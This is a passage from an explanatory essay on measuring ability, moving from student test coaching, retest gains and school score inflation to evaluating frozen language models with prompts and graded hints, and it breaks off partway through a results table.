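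*Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes two 24-question tests of skill at using clues like these. The 39 new medical students who took them averaged about 65 per cent, and their scores on the two tests correlated at 0.68, so some people seem to be consistently better at this than others. That makes test-wiseness harder to deal with than luck, because lucky guesses tend to average out over a longer test, while Paul will keep choosing the longest answer however many questions there are. Consistent differences in test-wiseness can even make a history test look more reliable.

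### Coaching for the SAT

The largest body of research on coaching concerns the SAT, an American university entrance test. In *Issues of Effectiveness and Equity in the Coaching Controversy* (1981), Messick distinguished three ways in which coaching could raise a score. The Carnegie Foundation's *Coaching and Test Validity* (2007) works out what each would mean for a borderline applicant:

| What coaching improves | Ability | Accuracy of the score | Effect on the admission decision |
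|---|---|---|---|
| The skills that the test measures | Rises | Unchanged | A correct rejection becomes a correct acceptance |
| Pacing, confidence, familiarity with the questions | Unchanged | Improves | A mistaken rejection becomes a correct acceptance |
| Tricks for picking answers | Unchanged | Gets worse | A correct rejection becomes a mistaken acceptance |

The first two outcomes resemble help that builds an ability and help that reveals one. Messick thought tricks played only an incidental part in professionally made tests. But the Carnegie Foundation found almost no research on how often each outcome occurs, and most studies measure only how much scores rise.

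The effect of coaching is hard to measure, because some of the rise in scores may come from practice alone. As the researcher Derek Briggs told Education Week (2001), "A gain is different from an effect." Students also choose whether to get coaching. *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* warns that coached and uncoached students may differ in ways that affect their scores, so a simple comparison of their gains will be biased.

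Random assignment avoids this problem. In 1973 Evans and Pike, researchers at the Educational Testing Service, which developed the SAT, randomly assigned students to Saturday classes on particular types of mathematics question or to more general advice. Seven weeks of classes added about 25 points on a scale from 200 to 800, with a standard deviation of roughly 100. In 1980 Alderman and Powers randomly assigned students to their schools' preparation programmes, which raised verbal scores by about 4 to 16 points.

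Powers and Rock (1998), in *Effects of Coaching on SAT I*, studied commercial coaching, which these experiments did not test. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of more than 4,000 students, about 500 of whom had attended coaching programmes outside school. Using several methods to adjust for differences between coached and uncoached students, they estimated that coaching added 6 to 12 points on the verbal section and 13 to 26 on mathematics, perhaps a quarter of what the companies claimed. One large company's coaching seemed to add 31 to 38 points in mathematics and another's only 5 to 17. Later analyses of national data, including Briggs's, also point to small average effects, of about 5 to 10 points on the verbal section and 10 to 20 on mathematics.

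Some courses may raise scores much more than the average. *Coaching for the Scholastic Aptitude Test* (Becker, 1990) analysed 48 studies and found that coaching raised scores on average, but that the results varied considerably. FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, reports in *Redux* on a course run by the mathematics professor Jack Kaplan. His 34 students had 20 hours of classes and at least seven hours of individual tutoring. They gained an average of 78 points in mathematics, and Kaplan estimated that the course accounted for 63 of them. That estimate may be too high, because he taught and evaluated the course himself and did not assign students at random. With that much teaching, some of his students may also simply have learned more mathematics.

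The type of question also matters. When ETS added a section on analytical ability to the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools, Powers and Swinton posted study materials to randomly chosen candidates. About four hours of study raised their analytical scores by 53 points, on the same 200 to 800 scale. Few people can become much better at analytical reasoning in four hours, so most of the rise probably came from getting used to unfamiliar questions. The GRE's governing board removed the two types of question that were easiest to coach.

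### Do retest gains reflect general ability?

People tend to score higher when they retake a test of mental ability, even without coaching. In *Retesting in Selection* (2007), Hausknecht and colleagues combined 50 studies with more than 134,000 participants and found an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gain was larger when people were also coached or took the same form of the test twice.

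To find out what such gains consist of, some researchers use the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists attribute this to a general ability, g. The more strongly scores on a subtest correlate with g, the higher its g loading. A vocabulary subtest, for example, usually has a higher loading than one on copying symbols quickly. These researchers argue that if retesting raised g, people should gain most on the subtests with the highest loadings.

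Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier found the opposite in *Score Gains on g-Loaded Tests* (2007). Across 64 studies of retesting, with about 27,000 people, the correlation between g loadings and gains was −1.00 after statistical corrections. They also tested people in South Africa on visual puzzles before and after mediated training of the kind Feuerstein used. Gains were again smaller on items with higher g loadings, and the items' loadings fell after the training. They concluded that the gains contained no g, which would explain why they do not carry over to other tests.

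That conclusion is stronger than the method allows. A correlation shows where the gains were largest, but it cannot show that g stayed the same. Suppose g really rises by 0.2 standard deviations, and people also learn tricks specific to each subtest:

| g loading of subtest | Gain from higher g | Gain from tricks | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
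| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The correlation between loadings and total gains is −0.99, even though g has risen. To rule out a rise in g, researchers would have to fit a model that estimates the change in g separately from the changes specific to each subtest. The fall in loadings after training is also ambiguous. If training makes many items easy for nearly everyone, those items will distinguish less well between people, and their loadings can fall whether or not g has changed.

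Taking an intelligence test twice probably does not make people much more intelligent, and the pattern te Nijenhuis and colleagues found fits the narrow gains from cognitive training. But an ability can be real without being general. Someone who has learned to read maps may do no better on a vocabulary test. If retesting or mediation improves only a narrow skill, the higher score is good evidence of that skill but misleading as a measure of general intelligence.

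### Score inflation in schools

Whole school systems can raise scores without a matching rise in what pupils know, especially when officials judge schools by their test results. Researchers call this score inflation, and it can happen because a test covers only a small part of a subject. Daniel Koretz, in *Measuring Up* (2008), compares such tests to a vocabulary test, in which a short list of words stands for all the words a person might know. If a teacher found out which 40 words were on the list and taught only those, the class could get full marks and still have a poor vocabulary.

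Testing pupils in the same subject with a test their teachers haven't prepared them for can show whether scores have risen without a rise in ability. In 1991 Koretz and colleagues reported on a school district that had changed its mathematics test. Third graders' scores fell by about half a school year when the district introduced the new test, then recovered over the next few years. The researchers then gave some pupils the old test, and they scored about half a year lower than earlier pupils had when the district still used it. The pupils had apparently got better at whichever test their teachers were preparing them for.

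Fourth graders' reading scores on Kentucky's state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, according to Koretz's analysis. Over the same period, their scores fell slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with few consequences for schools. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the gains on the state test were "bogus". In Texas in the 1990s, minority students also gained much more on the state test than on NAEP. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* reports considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

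Kentucky was an extreme case. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the most thorough recent comparison, matches 628 two-year changes in state test scores with the NAEP changes for the same state, subject and grade. Between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic years, state scores rose by an average of 0.060 standard deviations every two years and NAEP scores by 0.014, so about three-quarters of the average state gain did not appear on NAEP. The gap varied over time, and there was none from 2011 to 2013.

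A gap between two tests doesn't prove inflation, because a state test follows the state's own curriculum and pupils may have made real progress on topics that NAEP hardly covers. Reardon and colleagues do not say how much of the gap comes from this and how much from teaching to the test. They also found that NAEP is a poor guide to any one state's progress over two years, because it tests only a sample of pupils. The reliability of its two-year changes was 0.49, about the same as that of Tom and Mira's gain scores. The average gap across hundreds of comparisons is much better evidence than a gap in a single state.

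Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that little evidence shows high stakes inflating scores by encouraging teaching to the test, and gives more weight to deliberate cheating by educators. The title refers to a finding from the 1980s that nearly every American state was reporting above-average scores. This objection mainly concerns who is to blame, since a class that saw the questions beforehand and one that practised only the usual topics would both do worse than expected on a second test.

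Another option is to build the second test into the first. One project planned to compare questions that follow predictable patterns with audit questions, which test the same content in ways that teachers could not have prepared for. The project is described in *Developing More Effective Test Based Accountability Improving Validity Under High Stakes Conditions*, from IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education. Suppose pupils at two schools start with 50 per cent on both kinds of question and later reach 70 per cent on the predictable ones. If one school reaches 68 per cent on the audit questions and the other only 54, most of the second school's rise is inflation. The audit questions have to keep changing, because teachers will start preparing pupils for them too.

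### Checking an individual's rise

An examiner can do something similar for one learner by changing the format. Suppose Nadia and Paul now take a history test with written answers, on which pupils who score 30 on the multiple-choice test average 24. Nadia gets 25 and Paul gets 17, because Paul's trick doesn't work without options to choose between. The comparison with other pupils is needed because almost everyone finds written answers harder. Written answers can also distort scores, since a pupil who knows history but writes slowly will do badly. This check changes only how the learner has to respond, whereas transfer tasks change the problem itself. Evaluators can use the check with language models too, since a model may also learn an answer format in training.

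An examiner can also give everyone the same practice before the first test. If all the pupils have seen old papers and heard the same advice about timing, unfamiliarity with the test is less likely to explain differences between their scores or later improvement. In a 1983 experiment, Powers and Alderman sent randomly chosen SAT candidates a booklet with advice on taking the test, a review of mathematics and a full practice test. Candidates who received it were less anxious and had a better idea of when to guess. Their mathematics scores rose by about 8 points, but their verbal scores did not clearly change.

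Equal practice does not guarantee equal familiarity with a test, because another hour adds little for a pupil who has had months of coaching, while a newcomer may need several. But some evidence suggests that such practice makes scores more meaningful. In 1985 Powers compared ten groups of GRE candidates who had been randomly assigned different preparation materials. In groups that spent more time preparing, analytical scores tended to follow university grades more closely, with a correlation of 0.70 between preparation time and the strength of that relationship. We would expect this if practice mainly removed irrelevant difficulty. With only ten groups, however, the true correlation could be as low as about 0.1.

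Researchers can also test whether scores still predict later grades after coaching. Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar (1998), in *The Effect of Coaching on the Predictive Validity of Scholastic Aptitude Tests*, compared randomly allocated coached and uncoached groups on the Israeli university entrance test. Coaching raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation and did not reduce the test's predictive validity. This result alone is weak evidence about whether ability improved. If coaching added the same number of points to every student's score without improving their ability, the coached students' scores would correlate with later grades exactly as before.

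Comparing coached and uncoached students who have the same score is more informative. If coaching raised scores without raising ability, the coached students should do worse at university. Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar found no such difference, but it would be small even if none of the gain reflected ability. If the test correlates with grades at 0.50, coached students would fall behind by only an eighth of a standard deviation, and a study would need about 750 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that.

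Checking whether test scores predict later results can also miss a trick that raises both. If Paul goes on to a university that sets multiple-choice exams, choosing the longest answer may keep earning him marks there. His test score would then predict his grades quite well, even though it overstates how much history he knows.

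## What changes when the learner is a model whose weights do not change?

Unlike Tom with letter series, a language model with frozen weights can go back to its starting point and try practice without hints. *Memory as Asset* (2026) describes early agents as largely stateless. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps and uses tools. The behavior of a stateless agent depends only on its current prompt and its context window, the limited text that a model can take in at once. When someone clears that text, nothing from the session remains. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most agents run on frozen models because updating the weights continually is costly and complicated.

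### Starting again from the same place

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same letter series with four different prompts, 100 times each, and clears the text after every run. These are the invented results:

| What the prompt adds | Right answers in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
| Three other series to try first, without feedback | 33 |
| "Take your time" | 34 |
| The rule for the series | 90 |

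With children, this comparison would need four separate groups, but the model can serve as its own control. Practice effects don't build up between runs, and differences between learners can't explain the differences in scores between rows. To measure the effect of practice, the evaluator has to include the practice in the prompt, as in the second row.

Chance still affects the scores, because models usually pick each piece of text partly at random. A model that solves this series 30 per cent of the time in the long run will often score anywhere from 21 to 39 in 100 runs, so the second and third rows are no evidence that practice or encouragement helped. Running each prompt 10,000 times would make a real difference of three or four points easy to see. Tom and Mira could take each test only once, which is partly why their gains were unreliable. But even 10,000 runs would cover only one series,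 and an evaluator who wants to know how well a model solves letter series in general needs to test it on many different ones.

The evaluator also has to make sure the model starts afresh. If ten series appear in one conversation, the earlier ones are part of the prompt for the later ones. Commercial products are harder to check. Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) that developers may insert instructions before the user's first message, filter the output or connect the model to a retrieval system, often without the user seeing it.

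Resetting also makes the delayed retest, which Belmont and Mitchell used with children, useless for a frozen model, because we know the result in advance. Without the rule in the prompt, the model goes back to about 30 right answers in 100, whether the prompt had cleared up a misunderstanding or taught a method from scratch. The evaluator can instead leave the rule in the prompt and set a new series that needs the same method. This tests transfer, but with the help still available, as when a pupil takes a test with the teacher's notes open.

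### Can a prompt build an ability?

A prompt can give a model information it didn't already have, even though the weights don't change. If a class moved to room 14 this morning and the prompt mentions it, the model can answer a question about where the class meets, although its training ended months ago. The weights help determine what the model does with a prompt, but that doesn't mean the model could already do it without the prompt. Similarly, the state of a child's brain before a lesson helps determine what the child will be able to do after it, but we don't conclude that the child could already do long division.

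A prompt can supply a rule as well as a fact. In a swapped-label task, the prompt contains film reviews with the usual labels exchanged, so that "a joy from start to finish" is labelled negative and "two wasted hours" positive. The model then labels a new review. It should call a good review negative if it can learn a new rule from the examples, but positive if the examples only help it recognise a familiar task.

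*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) describes the dispute between these two accounts. Supporters of the recognition account point out that random labels on the examples barely lower a model's accuracy, which suggests that the model uses the examples to identify the kind of task, not to learn which label belongs to which text. On the other account, the model learns from its prompt, and some researchers think its computations imitate gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training.

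Krishna Kumar tested eight fairly small open models with up to eight examples. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled 90 per cent of short film reviews correctly without any examples, so only about 10 per cent of its answers would have matched swapped labels. After it saw eight examples with the positive and negative labels swapped, about 53 per cent matched. He concludes that examples refine what a model already does but cannot redefine what a label means. The examples did change the model's answers a great deal, but they didn't teach it the new rule. If half the reviews were good, a program that called every review positive would match the swapped labels almost as often.

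Eight examples may be too few, or these models may be too small. Krishna Kumar cites earlier work in which very large models adopted swapped labels and smaller ones did not. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model did learn swapped labels for financial news, but it needed many more examples than it needed to adopt a persona. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that examples alone worked badly when researchers reversed "yes" and "no" on a navigation puzzle, and that fine-tuning worked much better.

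*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports more success. All its models, including two with little more than a billion weights, learned swapped labels from examples on tasks that involve understanding a given text. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because this study looked for gains from adding examples, and Llama also gained, rising from 10 to 53 per cent.

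Models may also use both task recognition and task learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) links each to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. To check that the two are independent, the researchers disabled each set of heads while the labels were swapped.

When a model follows two swapped labels, it plausibly already knew how to do the opposite of what is usual, and the examples only called this up, as a supporter of recognition could argue. But five labels can be assigned to five topics in 120 ways, and an evaluator could choose one at random after training had ended. A model that then labelled new texts correctly must have got the assignment from the prompt, even if it could already tell the topics apart. The prompt would have revealed an existing ability to sort the texts and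 added a new way of labelling them, which would last only until someone cleared the prompt.

### Weights, prompt or whole system

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that treating a test score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what it means to be capable. Such a theory has to specify whose capability it is. For example, a model might multiply five-digit numbers correctly 20 per cent of the time when simply asked, 70 per cent when prompted to work digit by digit, and 99 per cent with a calculator.

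The 99 per cent score measures the whole system. The model has to send the right numbers to the calculator, but the calculator does the multiplying. The 70 per cent score measures the weights together with those instructions. The ability of the weights alone is harder to state, because a model does nothing without a prompt, and even the plain question is a prompt. A claim about the weights therefore has to describe how they behave across many prompts.

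Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, think the right choice of subject depends on the purpose, and that evaluators should state which one they mean. They compare a model behind safety filters to a fragile glass in a protective box. The box makes the glass less likely to break but no less fragile. Someone shipping the box needs to know how likely the glass is to break inside it, while someone who might take the glass out needs to know how fragile it is on its own.

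Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal constitution, and wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. No two people have identical constitutions, but developers routinely run thousands of identical copies of a model. These copies have the same narrow abilities, even if only some have a calculator.

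What counts as help also depends on whether the weights or the product built on them is being assessed. If a company adds the digit-by-digit instructions to every customer's question, the instructions are a hint when the weights are assessed, but they are part of the product the customer uses, so 70 per cent is the product's score without help.

### Succeeding when it "tries"

It is too generous to say that a model's weights can do a task if at least one prompt leads to reliable success, because some prompts contain the answer. In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, without adding the numbers.

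They therefore propose that a model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Trying in this sense doesn't require intentions. An output counts as an attempt at addition if addition explains it better than any alternative. To test this, an evaluator can change 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and replace the symbol with "plus", which should not. The model instructed to output 57 fails because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. An evaluator can detect a supplied answer in the same way, by setting a new pencil problem.

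Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples help by getting a model to attempt the intended task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it does. Their account of worked examples fits the word-sorting case, in which the model misinterpreted "endings". It fits the swapped-label case less well, because those examples also contain the rule.

Definitions of ability based on trying have a well-known problem with cases where someone cannot bring themselves to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Keith Lehrer's example of a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he cannot make that choice, so it seems wrong to call him able. Similarly, a developer might train a model so that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. Harding and Sharadin accept that their account might still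 credit this model with the ability. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues propose a repair that requires some action leading to the result to be "practically available", but the encyclopedia objects that they don't explain what makes an action available. For a model, Harding and Sharadin suggest using the probability that it produces the relevant text, which an evaluator can estimate.

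Their account also does little to distinguish revealing an ability from building one, because the prompt that leads to success may contain a complete lesson. Suppose someone invents a card game today and puts the rules in a prompt, and a model trained last year plays it well. Its moves depend on the cards and not on the wording of the question, so it passes the test for trying. By this definition, the model could already play the game last year, before anyone had invented it. It is more informative to report that the model can play when given the rules in the prompt, which is an elicitation-relative ability.

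Voudouris and colleagues define a capability without reference to trying. They treat it as a disposition, like fragility, and would measure it by keeping the system fixed and making the task harder in a known way, such as adding digits to a sum. This produces a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the task gets harder. Evaluators have to define difficulty beforehand, since otherwise "hard" would only mean whatever the model gets wrong. This approach guides measurement better than a yes-or-no answer, but the researchers admit that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes problems hard for models.

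Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that explaining human abilities as dispositions to succeed when trying has some of the same problems as the older definition. Another difficulty arises when a test changes the thing it is testing. Philosophers imagine a fragile glass that would not break when hit, because it would turn to steel just before. A child who learns from the examiner's hints also changes during the test. A model's frozen weights stay the same, so whatever an evaluator finds out about them is still true afterward.

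### Who can do it alone tomorrow?

A frozen model that needs a worked example today will still need one next year, unlike the child Vygotsky described, who he believed would be able to do alone tomorrow what she can do with help today. The model's successor may not need the example, perhaps because the developer has trained it on similar ones. But the successor has different weights, and its abilities depend on what the developer decides to train, much as Olivia's progress depended on her school. A model's success with a prompt is therefore weak evidence about what the next model will do without one.

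Some agents can improve without waiting for a successor. *Memento-Skills* describes an agent that keeps a library of skills outside the model. For each task, the agent retrieves a relevant skill, uses the frozen model to carry it out, and revises the library according to the result. The agent's behaviour changes because the notes in its prompt change. In simplified form:

chance of success = the sum, over all notes, of (chance of retrieving the note × chance of success with it)

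Suppose an agent succeeds at a type of task 30 per cent of the time. It then stores a useful note. It retrieves the note on 80 per cent of such tasks, and when it does, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Its overall chance of success is now 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78 per cent. If someone deletes the note, the chance falls back to 30 per cent.

Testing a model with fixed weights is more like testing a child if the model can keep notes between sessions. It may do better on a second test because of what it stored during the first, so the order of the tests matters. A retest the next day becomes informative again, but the evaluator still needs new problems, because success on the old ones may only mean that the model wrote down the answers. Unlike with a child's memory, the evaluator can read the notes, save a copy before giving a hint, and restore that copy to try a different hint.

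Evaluators can also move one agent's memory to another. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which distinguishes what agents learn from experience from what they learn from instruction, describes an experiment that gives stored notes to a different model. That model can read the notes but not add to them, and the experiment compares its results with and without them. Suppose two models each solve 40 per cent of tasks without notes, and the first reaches 70 per cent with notes it has written. If the second also reaches 70 per cent with those notes, the notes probably contain most of what the first model learned. If the second stays at 40 per cent, the notes may work only for a model that can already do part of the task.

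Between sessions, a developer can also fine-tune a model on records of its work. Clearing the text then no longer removes what the model has learned, and it may later do alone what it first did with help. Harding and Sharadin would call the result a new model, although someone could equally regard the successive versions as one learner. The developer can keep the old weights and test both versions on the same problems, whereas an examiner who has given Tom hints cannot go back and test him as he was before them.

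## What do graded hints show about a language model?

An evaluator can reset a frozen model after each hint and so test every hint separately, which an examiner giving graduated prompts to a child cannot do. Researchers have used this method to measure how much a model's score depends on help. It is often less clear whether a hint helped the model use an ability it already had or gave away part of the answer.

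### Three zones of questions

In *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, Cui and Sachan (2025) sorted questions for each model into those it answers correctly alone, those it answers correctly only after seeing worked examples in the prompt, and those it gets wrong either way. They call the second group the model's zone of proximal development, after Vygotsky.

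The study tested eight Llama models, two at each of four sizes from 7 to 70 billion weights, one with extra training to follow instructions and one without. The models answered 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and 6,703 questions from EZStance, which ask whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral towards something.

Whether a question falls in the zone depends on which examples the model sees, so Cui and Sachan wanted the best ones. They collected candidates from the same dataset that resembled the test question, plus some dissimilar ones picked at random. In part of this search, they judged resemblance by the answers alone. They then added eight examples to the prompt one at a time, each time choosing the one that made the model most likely to produce the correct answer.

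With these examples, the instruction-trained model with 8 billion weights did about as well on mathematics as the two models with 70 billion. A common method that picks examples by similarity did around 20 per cent worse on average than the hand-picked examples. It also led the models to get some questions wrong that they had answered correctly alone. These errors lowered accuracy by up to 14 per cent on mathematics and 18 per cent on EZStance, and for one of the largest models they outweighed the gains. The errors don't show up in the three zones, because a question that a model solves alone stays in the same zone even if the model gets it wrong with examples.

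Cui and Sachan also measured how far the models' zones overlap, by dividing the number of questions two models share in a zone by the size of the smaller zone. These are the averages over pairs of models:

| Questions the model solves | Mathematics | EZStance |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Only with examples | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Not even with examples | 0.42 | 0.53 |

They conclude that each model has its own zone of proximal development. But the zones would differ even if every model found the same questions hard, because a strong model can solve many questions without the examples that a weak one needs. The overlap between models also depends on how many questions each one solves. If one model solves 90 per cent of the questions without help, it will by chance also solve about 90 per cent of the questions that any other model solves.

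Cui and Sachan used a statistical model much like Embretson's to predict which questions fall in the zone. It has one term for what a language model can do alone and another for what examples add, but its predictions did not use the examples themselves. Its predictions of success with examples scored 0.82 on mathematics but only 0.66 on EZStance, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cui and Sachan suggest that success on some tasks depends more on which examples the language model sees, which would explain the weaker predictions on EZStance. On mathematics, giving examples only where they seemed likely to help could match or beat always giving them for six of the eight language models, and it kept the prompts shorter.

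### Examples chosen with the answer in hand

Someone who knows the answer can choose examples that steer a model towards it. EZStance has only three possible answers, so a search for examples with similar answers will find examples with the same answer. The selection rule allows all eight examples to be labelled "against", and a model that repeats the most common label in its prompt would then be right without using the text.

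Trying many sets of examples and keeping the best can also produce right answers by luck. Suppose a model's answer on EZStance is effectively random but changes with the examples it sees. A researcher who tries ten sets of examples has a 98 per cent chance of getting the right label at least once.

Luck explains less of the success on mathematics problems, where the answer can be any number. But the examples include full solutions, and a search that uses the answer can find an example solved in nearly the same steps. The model still has to put in the right numbers, so success shows some ability. The task is closer to finishing a solution someone else began than to solving the problem from scratch.

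Cui and Sachan call their estimate of the zone a lower bound, because better examples may exist. They are right if the zone means every question that the model fails alone but can answer correctly with some set of examples. But the estimate could also be too high as a measure of what a model can learn from examples.

A researcher could help settle this by selecting examples in the same way for a wrong answer. If examples chosen to produce "against" do so about as often when the right answer is "for" as when it is "against", they are supplying the label. For mathematics, the researcher could keep the chosen examples and change the numbers in the question.

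Cui and Sachan also found that when they trained a model further, questions in its zone were easier to learn than those it could not solve even with examples. This is some evidence that the zones reflect a real difference between questions. But the result partly follows from their method, because they chose the examples using the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and their measure of learning depends on the same kind of probability.

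### What a hint gives away

A hint can raise a score just by improving the odds of a guess. Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of four-option questions right alone, and 60 per cent after a hint removes two wrong options. If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then:

alone: k + (1 − k) ÷ 4 = 0.40

with two options left: k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = 0.60

Both equations give k = 0.20. Corrected for guessing, the model scores 20 per cent with or without the hint, so the hint revealed no additional ability.

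This correction assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. Suppose that on every question it picks the right option 40 per cent of the time and each wrong option 20 per cent. If the hint removes two wrong options and changes nothing else, the model will be right 67 per cent of the time (0.4 ÷ 0.6). The correction would put k at 33 per cent, wrongly suggesting that the hint had uncovered new knowledge.

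An evaluator can avoid the assumption by running each question many times without the hint. For each question, the evaluator discards the runs in which the model chose an option that the hint would remove, then calculates the share of the remaining runs that are correct. The average of these shares is the predicted score with the hint, which is 60 per cent for the model that knows or guesses and 67 per cent for the model that leans towards the right option. Only a score above the prediction suggests that the hint did more than rule out answers.

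For other kinds of hint, it helps to measure how much information they contain, in bits. A message gives −log₂ p bits to someone who expected it with probability p. If someone has no idea which of four options is right, ruling out two wrong ones gives one bit and naming the answer gives two. If a model already assigns the right answer a probability of 90 per cent, naming it gives only 0.15 bits.

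van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, describe a test by Wen and colleagues that works this way. A model can put questions to a guide who knows the answer, and each reply costs the model its information in bits, calculated from what the model expected. This is fairer than counting hints, since Tom's fourth hint on the letter series gave away far more than his first. It also charges a model less for being told what it already half knew.

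But the number of bits in a hint doesn't show how much of the answer it gives away. "Yes" gives one bit to someone who thinks yes and no equally likely, and it fully answers the question. The first five digits of a ten-digit product give about 17 bits to someone with no idea of them, but leave half the digits to find. An evaluator therefore also needs to report how many bits the whole answer contains.

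### From subtasks to hint levels

An early test of graded help for agents used security competitions, in which teams search a computer system for a hidden string of text. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, gave eight models 40 such tasks. In one version the agent saw only the goal. In the other it first answered a series of smaller questions about the steps on the way, and the last question was the original task. These are the numbers of tasks each model completed in a single attempt:

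| Model | Goal only | With smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 |

The guidance added only four successes across all the models, and three models did worse with it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of guidance, because the step limits differed between the two conditions. An agent had 15 steps for the whole task without guidance, but five for each smaller question with it. A guided agent could therefore have more steps in total but only five for the final question, and its prompt included only its last three steps.

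These models are long out of date, and security tests have since become much larger. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a test from the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. They suggest that an evaluator could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model continue from there.

The tests also differ in how much of the answer the help reveals. In *EscapeBench* (2024), which tests agents on escape games, a stuck agent gets a hint with the next location and the action to take there. Completing that step shows only that the agent can follow an instruction. *Graders should cheat* (2025) proposes taking hints from the correct solution and adding more of them to create easier versions of a problem. These easier versions avoid a floor effect like the one in reading tests for beginners.

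Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, tested eight models on the last part of mathematics problems with three linked parts. They compared five conditions: no hint, a correct solution to the first part, a correct solution to the second, solutions to both written by a stronger model, and correct solutions to both. The solution to the first part raised accuracy by 5.5 points on average, and the solution to the second by 8.0. Solutions to both parts helped more than either alone, even when the stronger model had made mistakes, and correct solutions to both helped most.

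The last part builds directly on the second, so a model that has the second part's solution has less left to do. A larger rise in performance therefore does not necessarily mean that a hint revealed more ability.

Other hints were written for human solvers. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles from a website where authors often add hints to their own posts. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 21 of 38 puzzles with the hints and 17 without them. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 20 of 40 with hints and 14 without. Nearly all the difference came from puzzles with at least two hints.

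Sharma and colleagues also ran more than 200 puzzles without hints twice, using identical prompts. The overall scores barely changed, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right. At that rate, chance would typically change the number solved out of 40 by about two. Opus's six extra successes are therefore hard to attribute to chance, while GPT-6.1's four could more easily be due to it.

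Both models did better on puzzles without hints than on puzzles with them, probably because the puzzles with hints were harder. Comparing performance on different puzzles would therefore have been misleading.

### Forecasting from scores with hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues used small models' performance with hints to predict how larger models would perform without them. Developers often try to predict a large model's score from smaller models trained in the same way, but this fails when the small models all score near zero. The researchers therefore gave the small models hints from a correct solution with the final answer removed. They either showed the first part of the solution or hid some of its words at random, varying the amount shown in steps from none to all of the text.

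Accuracy rose smoothly as the models saw more, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones. The researchers could then fit one curve to all the scores. Leaving out limits for very low and very high scores, it has the form:

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(aC + bH + c))

Here C is the logarithm of the model's size or of the computing used to train it, H is the amount of help, and a, b and c are numbers estimated from the data. On this curve, more help has the same effect as a larger model. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model working alone. Across several families of models, these forecasts were typically off by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for forecasts that used only scores without hints.

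The researchers also tried giving the models the full answers to some questions, chosen at random. Forecasts based on partial solutions were better than forecasts based on these answers. This is good evidence that what a model does with a partial solution depends on its ability, not just on how much the evaluator has told it. But the forecasts are for larger models in the same family, since a frozen model will not improve. Only one of the five families was designed for studying how performance grows with training.

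Some models could not use the help. In that family, all but the largest models solved at most 12 per cent of school mathematics problems when given the beginning of the solution, even when they were given all of it except the answer.

To help such models more, van Adrichem and colleagues combined each model's choice of the next piece of text with that of a stronger model, which had the solution in its prompt. This produced accurate forecasts for that family. However, with moderate to high amounts of help, scores improved when the researchers removed the weaker model's contribution, so a high score at that point measures the stronger model's ability.

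### Controls for a hint ladder

Suppose an evaluator returns to the series N G O H P I Q J, which a model solves in 30 per cent of runs. The evaluator adds different texts to the prompt, with thousands of runs for each. The evaluator then leaves the series and the added text in the prompt and sets new series of the same kind without further help. These are the invented results:

| Text added to the prompt | Original series | New series |
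|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% |
| A remark about the weather, as long as the hint | 29% | 30% |
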